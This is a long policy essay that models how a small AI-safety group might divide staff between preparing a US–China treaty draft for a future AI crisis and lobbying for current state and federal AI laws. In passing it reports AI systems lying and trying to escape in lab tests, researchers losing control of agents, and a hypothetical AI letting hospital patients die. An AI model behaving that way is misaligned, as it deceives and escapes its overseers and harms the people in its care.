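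The EU's rules go further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice calls for a detailed safety report on each model. The European Commission can now fine developers, test models itself and restrict their sale. These powers could stop a dangerous product from reaching Europeans, but they are less useful against an American company's unreleased model, because the company can keep using it for its own research at home.

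Congress has passed nothing comparable, but the proposals have become much stronger. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also block state laws on AI development for three years. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a narrower bill on the same day that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, but that it too would override state laws.

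*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of December 4. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

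The last column of this table is a set of guesses about how much each measure is worth compared with a working US–China pause.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest requirement | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | 2% |
| RAISE Act | Signed | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Under 1% on top of SB 53 |
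| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters | 10% |
| EU AI Act | In force | Reduce serious risks or lose access to the European market | 5% |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Submit to outside evaluation, with a federal power to block models | 10% |
| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Get a licence before releasing a model | 20% |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept limits on how fast models improve | 30% |

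The SAFE AI Act gets the highest figure because most leading developers are American, so the law could slow them without China's consent. Someone who thinks China would then overtake them might value the law at zero or less. House Speaker Mike Johnson made roughly that objection in September, when he said the US would lose its edge under a moratorium.

The figure also assumes that the law takes effect in time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in June 2027, those parts would take effect in December 2028, three years before the deadline in the running example. If the deadline were two years away instead of five, they would take effect at about the deadline.

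### Putting r and b together

Congress is unlikely to pass any of the federal bills soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no safety bill had a critical mass of support, and quotes Johnson saying that the companies could regulate themselves. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take over Congress that month, which may help, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

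The organisation's original project, a new rule on reporting accidents, is also partly out of date, since California and New York already have one. The obvious replacement is to extend California's law to unreleased models and to incidents in which nobody gets hurt, the gap the Hugging Face incident exposed. This table compares that project with two federal ones, again using invented inputs. The last column assumes the draft treaty adds one percentage point to the chance of a good agreement after a usable crisis.

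| Project | Rise in chance of passage from all supporters' work | Organisation's share | r | b | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend California's reporting law | 15 points | One-fifth | 3 points | 2% | 6% |
| Pass a federal audit law | 15 points | One-thirtieth | 0.5 points | 10% | 5% |
| Pass a federal law with strong limits | 6 points | One-sixtieth | 0.1 points | 30% | 3% |

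The break-even probability was 40% with the original figures for the reporting rule. It falls this far because a realistic b is much smaller. A modest law is easier to influence but prevents little. A strong law would prevent much more, but it attracts so many advocates and opponents that one small group hardly changes its chances of passing.

A small group may do better by improving a bill that others are already promoting. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models to the bill after the Hugging Face incident. Suppose such a bill has a 20% chance of passing, and good technical work raises the chance that the final text includes a particular clause by 10 percentage points. The work then adds 2 points to the chance that the clause becomes law. If the clause is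 worth 4% of the pause, the break-even probability is 8%.

Before comparing these figures with its example of a 9% chance of a usable crisis before the deadline, the organisation has to adjust the 9% for a year of drafting and for the draft going stale. With the earlier rates of decay, the 9% becomes about 4% if the draft loses value as fast as political influence, and about 7% if it loses value as slowly as technical research. On these inputs the two options are close to equal, and an error of a factor of three in almost any input would make one clearly better. The value of state laws is especially uncertain, because Congress could still override them.

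### The case for not waiting

The MIRI researchers argue for acting now because a suitable warning shot may never come. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that an AI system people can still stop is probably much weaker than the kind that could kill everyone. Its accidents will therefore seem to be about something else, as an AI-assisted pandemic probably would. The supplement also points out that AI systems have already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that most people responded with indifference.

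These are good reasons for a low p, but the formula already includes p. A low chance of a crisis makes the draft less valuable, but it doesn't make a law easier to pass today. If politicians were unmoved by the laboratory results, they may also be unmoved by the organisation's lobbyist. The argument works best against people who plan to do nothing until a disaster, and according to the supplement itself, a shock will help only if people in government are ready for it.

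An AI researcher who has followed the debate for more than 15 years has a more hopeful theory. The researcher expects politicians to treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power once they understand that an AI catastrophe could kill them. Governments often wait for a disaster before they regulate, but in most of those cases the politicians' own lives were not at risk. The theory's main example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the US and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament and disagreed only on the details.

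The nuclear example can equally support the opposite view. The American government understood the danger early but still built the bomb, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, and the arms race continued. The two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war. So leaders who know that their own lives are at stake may still race, as in Tan's model, and a frightening event may help them to agree.

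Recent events give the theory some support. In September Trump called the danger a "hoax", but by early December the White House task force had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, Hashim and colleagues report. Nobody died in an AI disaster in between. But the summer's incidents may have mattered as much as the arguments did. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) recalls hearing about an existential threat for years, but he also cites researchers losing control of AI agents. The theory is also hard to test, because its supporters can always say that a leader who fails to act has not really understood.

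The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, argues that a shock persuades only people who already have a picture of the danger. The founder imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides to let thousands of patients die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and some of the rest are arguing about end-of-life care. The founder compares a prepared mind to a row of dominoes, with the event knocking over only the first. The founder already knew a good deal about language and computing when ChatGPT was released, and its release had that effect, leading the founder to leave another career to campaign.

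On this view, campaigners should give people a general understanding of the risk, because nobody can predict which accident will happen. That would help explain why officials paid so little attention to the four incidents before the one at Hugging Face.

One reply is that a trusted interpreter can sometimes help unprepared leaders understand a crisis in a few days. The Hugging Face incident reached the UN Security Council partly because OpenAI itself said it was serious, although few of the leaders involved can have studied AI risk. People's existing beliefs can also push them towards unhelpful responses, as with American gun laws after mass shootings. An official who sees AI mainly as a competition with China may respond to an accident by asking for a faster national programme.

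Public education is a form of crisis preparation, so even if the founder is right, the argument is mostly a reason to prefer one kind of preparation over another, not a reason for the organisation to lobby for a reporting rule. It suggests that a draft treaty will do little good if nobody outside the organisation understands what it is for.

### How the two bets affect each other

Work on immediate policy often produces material for a later crisis. SB 1047 failed, but the debate about it led to an expert report that helped shape SB 53 a year later. The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). This persistence is normal. After the first two years, lobbying continued on 87 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. A bill that fails in a quiet year has also been through hearings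 and objections, unlike a private draft.

If a year of lobbying also adds an amount a to the chance of a good agreement after a usable crisis, the break-even probability becomes:

p* = r × b / ((s1 − s0 − a) × B)

For the project to extend California's law, p* was 6%. It rises to 8.6% if a is 0.3 points and to 30% if a is 0.8 points. A small side benefit from lobbying matters this much because the draft itself seems to add only about one point. Lobbying in California would probably do little for talks between the US and China. A federal bill on inspecting data centres would do more, because negotiators could use the same methods in a treaty. The draft can also help immediate policy if a legislator borrows its clauses, and the organisation should count that benefit too.

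A law passed now may also make a usable crisis less likely. That would mean fewer accidents, but also a slightly lower chance of an international agreement. Suppose the extended reporting law cut the 9% chance of a usable crisis by a fifth, and that such a crisis had a 10% chance of leading to a good pause. Raising the law's chance of passage by 3 points would then lower the chance of a pause by about 0.005 percentage points, less than a tenth of what the lobbying is worth. The benefit of avoiding accidents would almost certainly outweigh that loss.

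Reporting laws could also raise p by revealing accidents that companies now keep quiet and making harm easier to trace to AI. Rules that prevent small accidents are more worrying because, as Leicht argues, the first visible disaster might then be very large.

Early campaigning also has drawbacks. People may ignore a group that predicts disaster every year when one happens. A serious bill also prompts its opponents to organise, and the money they raise would still be available during a crisis. In August 2025, after the fights over state AI laws, investors and technology executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

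The opposition has not been decisive so far. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The leading federal bills of December 2026 are stronger than SB 1047, which many people thought too extreme two years earlier. The early campaigns may have made later ones easier, or more capable AI might have changed politicians' minds anyway.

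### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose an immediate policy that is mostly preparation. They assume that AI could cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the ability to do so takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later, an approach they call *radical optionality*.

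Immediate policy would mean laws that give officials information and skills. Companies would report on their most advanced models to a federal agency, and independent auditors would later check the companies' safety plans. Employees could report a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would hire more experts, test models themselves and help companies protect their models from theft. Most of this would be a very small burden on the companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

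Some of these measures have a reasonable chance of passing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre. A permanent testing centre would be useful in far more cases than the draft treaty, whether the next crisis was a cyberattack, an escaped model or something nobody had predicted.

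One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information rather than power, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Another objection is that private standards and inspectors could do the job better. Winter and Bullock accept that private bodies are often quicker and more expert, but argue that somebody has to license the inspectors and that a voluntary body cannot stop a company that ignores it.

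They take the risk of government abuse more seriously, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime. Their position conflicts with that of Wilkinson and colleagues, who want governments to have crisis powers ready, and with the halting orders in the SAFE AI Act. Without such powers, a government with excellent evidence that a model was dangerous might still need months to pass a law against it, which could be too late if the deadline were six months away.

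People who want to halt advanced AI object that preparing to regulate it lets companies continue in the meantime. Winter and Bullock reply that they should support these measures anyway, because a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future. Although a voter can easily support both, an organisation with one year's budget has to choose how to divide its time between whistleblower protections and a treaty.

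Their argument about money has a similar weakness. They write that the stakes are high enough to justify paying for a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted. That may be true for a government that can borrow billions, but it can't help a small group choose between projects, because the draft treaty would also meet that standard. The group still has to estimate r and b. For a law that builds capacity, b depends largely on how likely governments are to use that capacity, so b can be high only if p is reasonably high or officials will act without a crisis.

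One item on their list, a conditional rule, would narrow the difference between the two bets. A legislature can pass such a rule now, but it takes effect only if a stated event occurs. For example, it might order a 90-day halt to the largest training runs after an AI system copies itself outside its developer's control. Legislators might accept this more readily than an immediate halt because it costs companies nothing unless the event happens, and nobody would need to draft or pass anything during the crisis. The trigger is hard to choose and could go out of date as quickly as SB 1047's cost threshold, so a regulator would need to be able to update it as the technology changed.

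## Dividing effort between the two and revising the division

An organisation with ten staff and three years can both prepare for a crisis and lobby, so it has to decide how many people to put on each. It is easiest to start with the two extremes, in which all ten people do the same kind of work.

### Ten people for three years

All values here are in percentage points of the chance of a working US–China pause, so a project worth 0.1 is as good as raising that chance by 0.1 points.

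| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Five years away | Assumed |
| Time to finish a usable draft | One year | Assumed |
| Yearly rate at which the draft loses value | 0.1 | Assumed, between Cook and Corlouer's guesses for research (0.03) and influence (0.25) |
| Marginal effect of preparation, all ten staff | 2.4 points | Scaled up from the earlier estimate of 1 point |
| Rise in the chance of passing state rules, all ten staff | 7.2 points, added up over several rules | Scaled up from an assumed 3 points |
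| Value of one such rule | 2% of a pause | Assumed |
| Help that lobbying gives to a later agreement | None | Assumed |

The scaling assumes that the earlier estimates were for five people working for one year. Ten people for three years is six times as much work, but it has only 2.4 times the effect because later staff add less than earlier ones.

Lobbying is worth 7.2 × 2%, or 0.14 points. Dividing that by 2.4 gives a break-even probability of 6%. That threshold is the same in all three outlooks below, which differ only in how often usable crises occur. The third column gives the chance that the draft is finished when the first usable crisis occurs, weighted by how much of the draft's value is left.

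| Outlook | Usable crises a year (assumed) | Weighted chance | Value of preparation | Value of lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usable crisis is likely soon | 0.3 | 44% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Crises are common but rarely usable | 0.02 | 6.2% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No usable crisis comes before the deadline | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.14 |

The first outlook implies a 78% chance of a usable crisis within five years, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% chance of a seriously harmful AI event by 2031 that follows from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The second assumes that one alarming event happens a year and that one in fifty is usable. The organisation could count more events as alarming, since at least five occurred in the year to July 2026, but most of the extra ones would be minor, so it would have to lower the usable share.

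Nobody knows which of the three outlooks is right. If the organisation gives them chances of 10%, 60% and 30%, the weighted average chance is 8.2%. Preparation is then worth 0.20 points and lobbying 0.14. More than half of the 8.2% comes from the outlook that the organisation considers least likely.

### Dividing the staff

Putting all ten people on the better project would be a mistake if the first few people on each project achieve the most. Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that early effort normally achieves the most in fields with many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policies. Suppose the problems vary enormously in difficulty and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. People solve the easy ones first, so returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same extra benefit.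 *Part 4* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a companion essay, finds support for this pattern in data on drug approvals, research progress and other fields.

With x people on preparation and y on immediate policy, the total value is:

a × ln(1 + x) + b' × ln(1 + y)

Here a and b' measure how productive each kind of work is, and a already includes the chance of a crisis. One more person on preparation adds about a / (1 + x), and one more lobbyist adds about b' / (1 + y). If the two differ, moving someone to the more productive side helps, so the best division makes them equal. With N people in total, that gives:

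x = a(N + 2) / (a + b') − 1

For N = 10, a = 3 and b' = 1, the organisation should assign eight people to preparation and two to immediate policy. Although preparation is three times as productive, the first two people on immediate policy are worth more than a ninth and tenth on preparation. The organisation should put everyone on one side only if that side is at least 11 times as productive as the other.

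In the worked example, b' is 0.06 and a is the weighted chance of a crisis multiplied by one point. If a usable crisis is likely soon, nearly all ten people should prepare. If crises are rarely usable, they should split evenly between preparing and lobbying, and if no crisis is coming, everyone should lobby. With the average chance of 8.2%, six should prepare and four should lobby. That division is worth 0.256 points, 30% more than having everyone prepare. An even split is worth 0.254 points, so assigning one person to the wrong task makes very little difference.

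Returns may diminish more slowly than this. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve. With that curve, the value of one more person is divided by (1 + x) to the power 0.375, instead of by 1 + x. The six-to-four division becomes seven to three, and the eight-to-two division becomes ten to nothing. The flatter the curve, the smaller the advantage needed to justify putting everyone on one side.

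Putting all the effort into one side is also right when a project achieves nothing below a minimum size. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule fails when one prize is much larger than the rest, and a treaty may be that kind of prize. If preparation were worthless unless all ten people worked on it, an even split would be worth only 0.11 points, less than putting all ten on either side. In Cook and Corlouer's model, where success also rises slowly with spending at first, a funder with a tenth of the standard budget does best to save until it can afford to reach the range where success rises quickly.

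The organisation's best division also depends on what other groups are doing. Suppose other groups already have 40 people lobbying and five preparing, and their work is interchangeable with the organisation's. On the same curves, the best division for all 55 people would have about 32 preparing. The organisation should therefore put all ten of its staff on preparation, even though the field as a whole should do both. Some groups have to specialise for other reasons. A group that campaigns against one party's candidates, for example, will struggle to host neutral talks between officials.

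### Which inputs matter most

Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The last column shows how many of the ten people should then prepare, compared with six in the central case. The ranges are assumptions unless they come from earlier estimates.

| Input | Central value | Range | Staff on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect of preparation, all ten staff | 2.4 points | 0 to 9.6 | 0 to 9 |
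| Value of a state rule | 2% of a pause | 0.5% to 8% | 9 to 2 |
| Rise in the chance of passage, all ten staff | 7.2 points | 2.4 to 14.4 | 9 to 4 |
| Chance that a usable crisis is likely soon | 10% | 2% to 30% | 4 to 8 |
| Usable share of events in the second outlook | 2% | 0.5% to 7% | 5 to 8 |
| Deadline | 5 years | 3 to 13 | 5 to 7 |
| Time to finish the draft | 1 year | 6 months to 2 years | 6 to 5 |
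| Yearly rate at which the draft loses value | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.25 | 6 to 5 |

If the organisation had to put all ten people on one side, changing any input except the last could reverse the choice. When it can divide its staff, changing most of the inputs moves only one or two people. The exceptions are the marginal effect of preparation and the two inputs for the rules.

Those three therefore deserve more time than forecasting crises does. A few conversations with treaty officials could show that preparation has almost no effect, while months of work on how quickly a draft becomes outdated would shift about one person from one effort to the other.

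The long end of the range for the deadline comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. The deadline could come well before then, because the survey's definition requires AI to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in office jobs, and a less capable system could be dangerous. The table doesn't account for the extra time a later deadline would give new laws to work.

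### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The Drake equation estimates how many alien civilisations could contact us. People fill it in by multiplying their best estimates of the factors, which suggests that aliens should be common (Slate Star Codex, *SSC Journal Club*, 2018). In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle of their absence comes from this method, which treats very uncertain factors as if they were known.

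The value of preparation is also a product of uncertain factors. If every factor takes its central value, preparation is worth 36% more than lobbying. But suppose the chance of a crisis, the effect of preparation, the rise in the chance of passage and the value of a rule could each be a third of its central value, equal to it, or three times as large, with all three equally likely. Preparation then beats lobbying in 50 of the 81 combinations, and its value ranges from a sixtieth of lobbying's to 110 times as much.

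Using a range instead of a single best guess can also change the average. A factor that is equally likely to be a third, one or three times the best guess averages 1.44 times that guess. The product of two such independent factors averages about twice the product of the best guesses. In this example, lobbying's estimate rises by the same proportion, so the comparison is unaffected. But an organisation that used averages for its favourite project and best guesses for the other would roughly double the favourite's relative value without justification.

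The ranges should reflect how wrong the estimates might be. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by late 2030. That interval describes the panel's average answer, so the true chance could be well outside it if most of the experts share the same mistake.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents the closest published model to this one. It compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of a little extra work in each case is the chance of facing that case multiplied by the chance that the extra work would solve the problem. Researchers at the institute supplied the inputs. By their median estimate, early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival, but much less work would be done in time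 for it. Extra work on early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that work today mainly attracts more work later, preparing for late arrival was about 50% more valuable.

Combining the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. No one researcher may have held either set of views, but Cotton-Barratt notes that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. Cotton-Barratt was still willing to conclude that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and suggested a portfolio of separate efforts.

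Correlation between the chance of a usable crisis (p) and the marginal effect of preparation (s1 − s0) matters too. Suppose p is either 2% or 14%, and the marginal effect is either 0.4 or 4.4 points, with equal chances. The averages are 8% and 2.4 points. The value of preparation then depends on which values occur together:

| How the two are related | Value of preparation |
|---|---|
| High p goes with a high marginal effect | 0.31 |
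| Independent | 0.19 |
| High p goes with a low marginal effect | 0.07 |

Lobbying is worth 0.14, so the third case reverses the decision. A thaw between Washington and Beijing would produce the first case, because more crises would be usable and both governments would be more willing to sign. Widespread fear of AI could produce the third. More crises would then be usable, but foreign ministries and larger institutes would write their own drafts, so the organisation's drafts would add little. The simplest way to handle this is to estimate the marginal effect for each outlook and multiply it by that outlook's p before averaging.

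### Work that serves both bets

Some work avoids the choice because it is useful in several kinds of crisis, or if none comes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends ten measures for the US government, including emergency drills, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI threats, and regular interviews with employees of AI companies. Drills are useful mainly in an emergency, but officials could also use the interviews now to learn which safety rules companies are ignoring.

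Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They work at MIRI and want governments to use it for a long halt, but they argue that it would also be useful to people who doubt that AI will escape control, because it would help against terrorism and other threats. Research into monitoring large computing centres, for example, could support an American audit law now and inspections under a treaty later.

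Some of this can be done without agreement between rival governments. Chatham House points out that international bodies can write their own emergency protocols. The Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis, and it could extend them to shocks caused by AI.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such work without forecasting which crisis will come. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Influenza topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, and the plans for it did not account for people without symptoms spreading the virus, as they did with COVID-19. In capability-based planning, a government instead identifies what it would need to be able to do in many different crises.

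Mengesha and colleagues first collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. This makes it harder to fill the list with whichever threat is getting the most attention. Of the 15 planning scenarios the US government drew up in the 2000s, for example, 12 involved terrorism.

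They then listed 65 capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether the crisis creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three. Finally, the government chooses a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. A *no-regret* rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm. Other rules select only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, that have no substitute, that impose no burden on outsiders, or that protect against the worst cases.

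In a pilot, coordination ranked first under the no-regret rule and most of the other rules. The two leading capabilities were mobilising institutions at home and taking joint action with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts already exist among AI companies, regulators and allies. Both are cheap, and a small organisation could do much of the checking.

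The ranking changed when only decisive capabilities counted. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed models in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the pilot's 13 capabilities at once. If that is right, a government with excellent contacts but no means of shutting a model down might be barely better off than one with neither. Returns on preparation would then be closer to all-or-nothing than to logarithmic.

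The pilot is too small to settle this. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, nobody outside the team took part, and no capability had more than two ratings. The method leaves out probabilities but still weights classes of scenarios implicitly, because a class with more scenarios counts for more. It doesn't measure what any government can already do or determine how much to spend or when. "No-regret" means only that a capability helps without backfiring, so spending a salary on it could still be worse than spending that salary on lobbying.

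The organisation can value such work with its formula by adding up the separate benefits. Suppose a network of officials and engineers would be useful in a quarter of possible futures, compared with 8% for the draft treaty, but would add only half a percentage point to the chance of a good outcome in those futures. That benefit is worth 0.125 points. If the same contacts also raised the chance of passing an audit law by half a point, and the law were worth 10% of a pause, they would add another 0.05 points. The total of 0.175 points is more than lobbying is worth and almost as much as the draft treaty is worth.

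### Spending in stages

The organisation doesn't have to commit all three years at the start. Two people could spend three months on a first version, using less than 2% of the total staff time. They would search for existing drafts, write a short outline of an agreement and a checklist for the first week of a crisis, and ask a few officials what their governments would refuse.

Suppose preparation is equally likely to be useless or twice as effective as the central estimate. If the organisation never finds out which, its best division of staff is worth 0.256 points. If it found out for certain in the first three months, it would put everyone on lobbying in the first case and eight people on preparation in the second, and the average value would rise to 0.285 points. A real test would be less conclusive, but even part of that 11% gain would justify running one.

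Mengesha and colleagues leave out the signs that should trigger more spending, so the organisation has to choose its own. It should write them down before the work begins, when nobody has a finished draft to defend. These are examples:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Another group has a good draft that officials have read | Stop drafting and offer to help that group |
| Officials from both countries send detailed comments | Expand from two people to six |
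| Washington and Beijing open formal talks on limits to AI | Expand to eight and shorten the text to fit the talks |
| A new way of building AI makes a main clause useless | Update that clause before doing anything else |
| An AI accident leads governments to call emergency talks | Move everyone who can help for two weeks, then recalculate |
| A safety bill is about to get a floor vote | Lend two people to the lobbying team |
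| No serving official has read the draft after a year | Keep one person part-time on upkeep and move the rest |

Signs of faster AI progress should shorten the assumed deadline. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected them to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A total near $31 billion would be weak evidence of rapid progress by itself, since fraud can grow for other reasons, but the 2026 figure will be available long before the deadline.

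A review every six months would catch slower changes. Reviewers should consider what the next six months of work would add, regardless of how much work has already gone into the draft. Keeping one or two people's time unassigned would also help, because a crisis and an important vote may come in the same month.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can make the calculation look better or worse than it should:

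- Counting one benefit twice. If a hotline between governments matters only because it saves a month of negotiation, the organisation can't count the month and then add a separate bonus for better communication.
- Assuming that every crisis helps. In Tan's model, a limited disaster may leave the race unchanged or even speed it up.
- Leaving out the harm from a bad response. Suppose all ten people's work adds 2.4 points to the chance of a good agreement but also adds one point to the chance of an equally harmful one. Preparation falls from 0.20 to 0.11 points, below lobbying.
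- Leaving out delay. If officials used the draft as an excuse to wait, and this cut the chance of a federal audit law by half a point, the loss of 0.05 points would cancel almost all of preparation's lead.
- Taking credit for other people's work. Crediting the small group's draft with the full 4.5 points that any usable text might add, instead of 1, would cut the break-even probability from 6% to just over 1%. The same applies to lobbying for safeguards that companies would soon adopt to protect their own business.
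- Judging the decision by whether a crisis came. Cotton-Barratt observes that work on a 1% possibility will usually look like a waste afterwards, and that people avoid such work because they dislike looking silly. If the organisation's 8.2% was reasonable, its draft will probably go unused, and that alone won't mean that six people was the wrong number.
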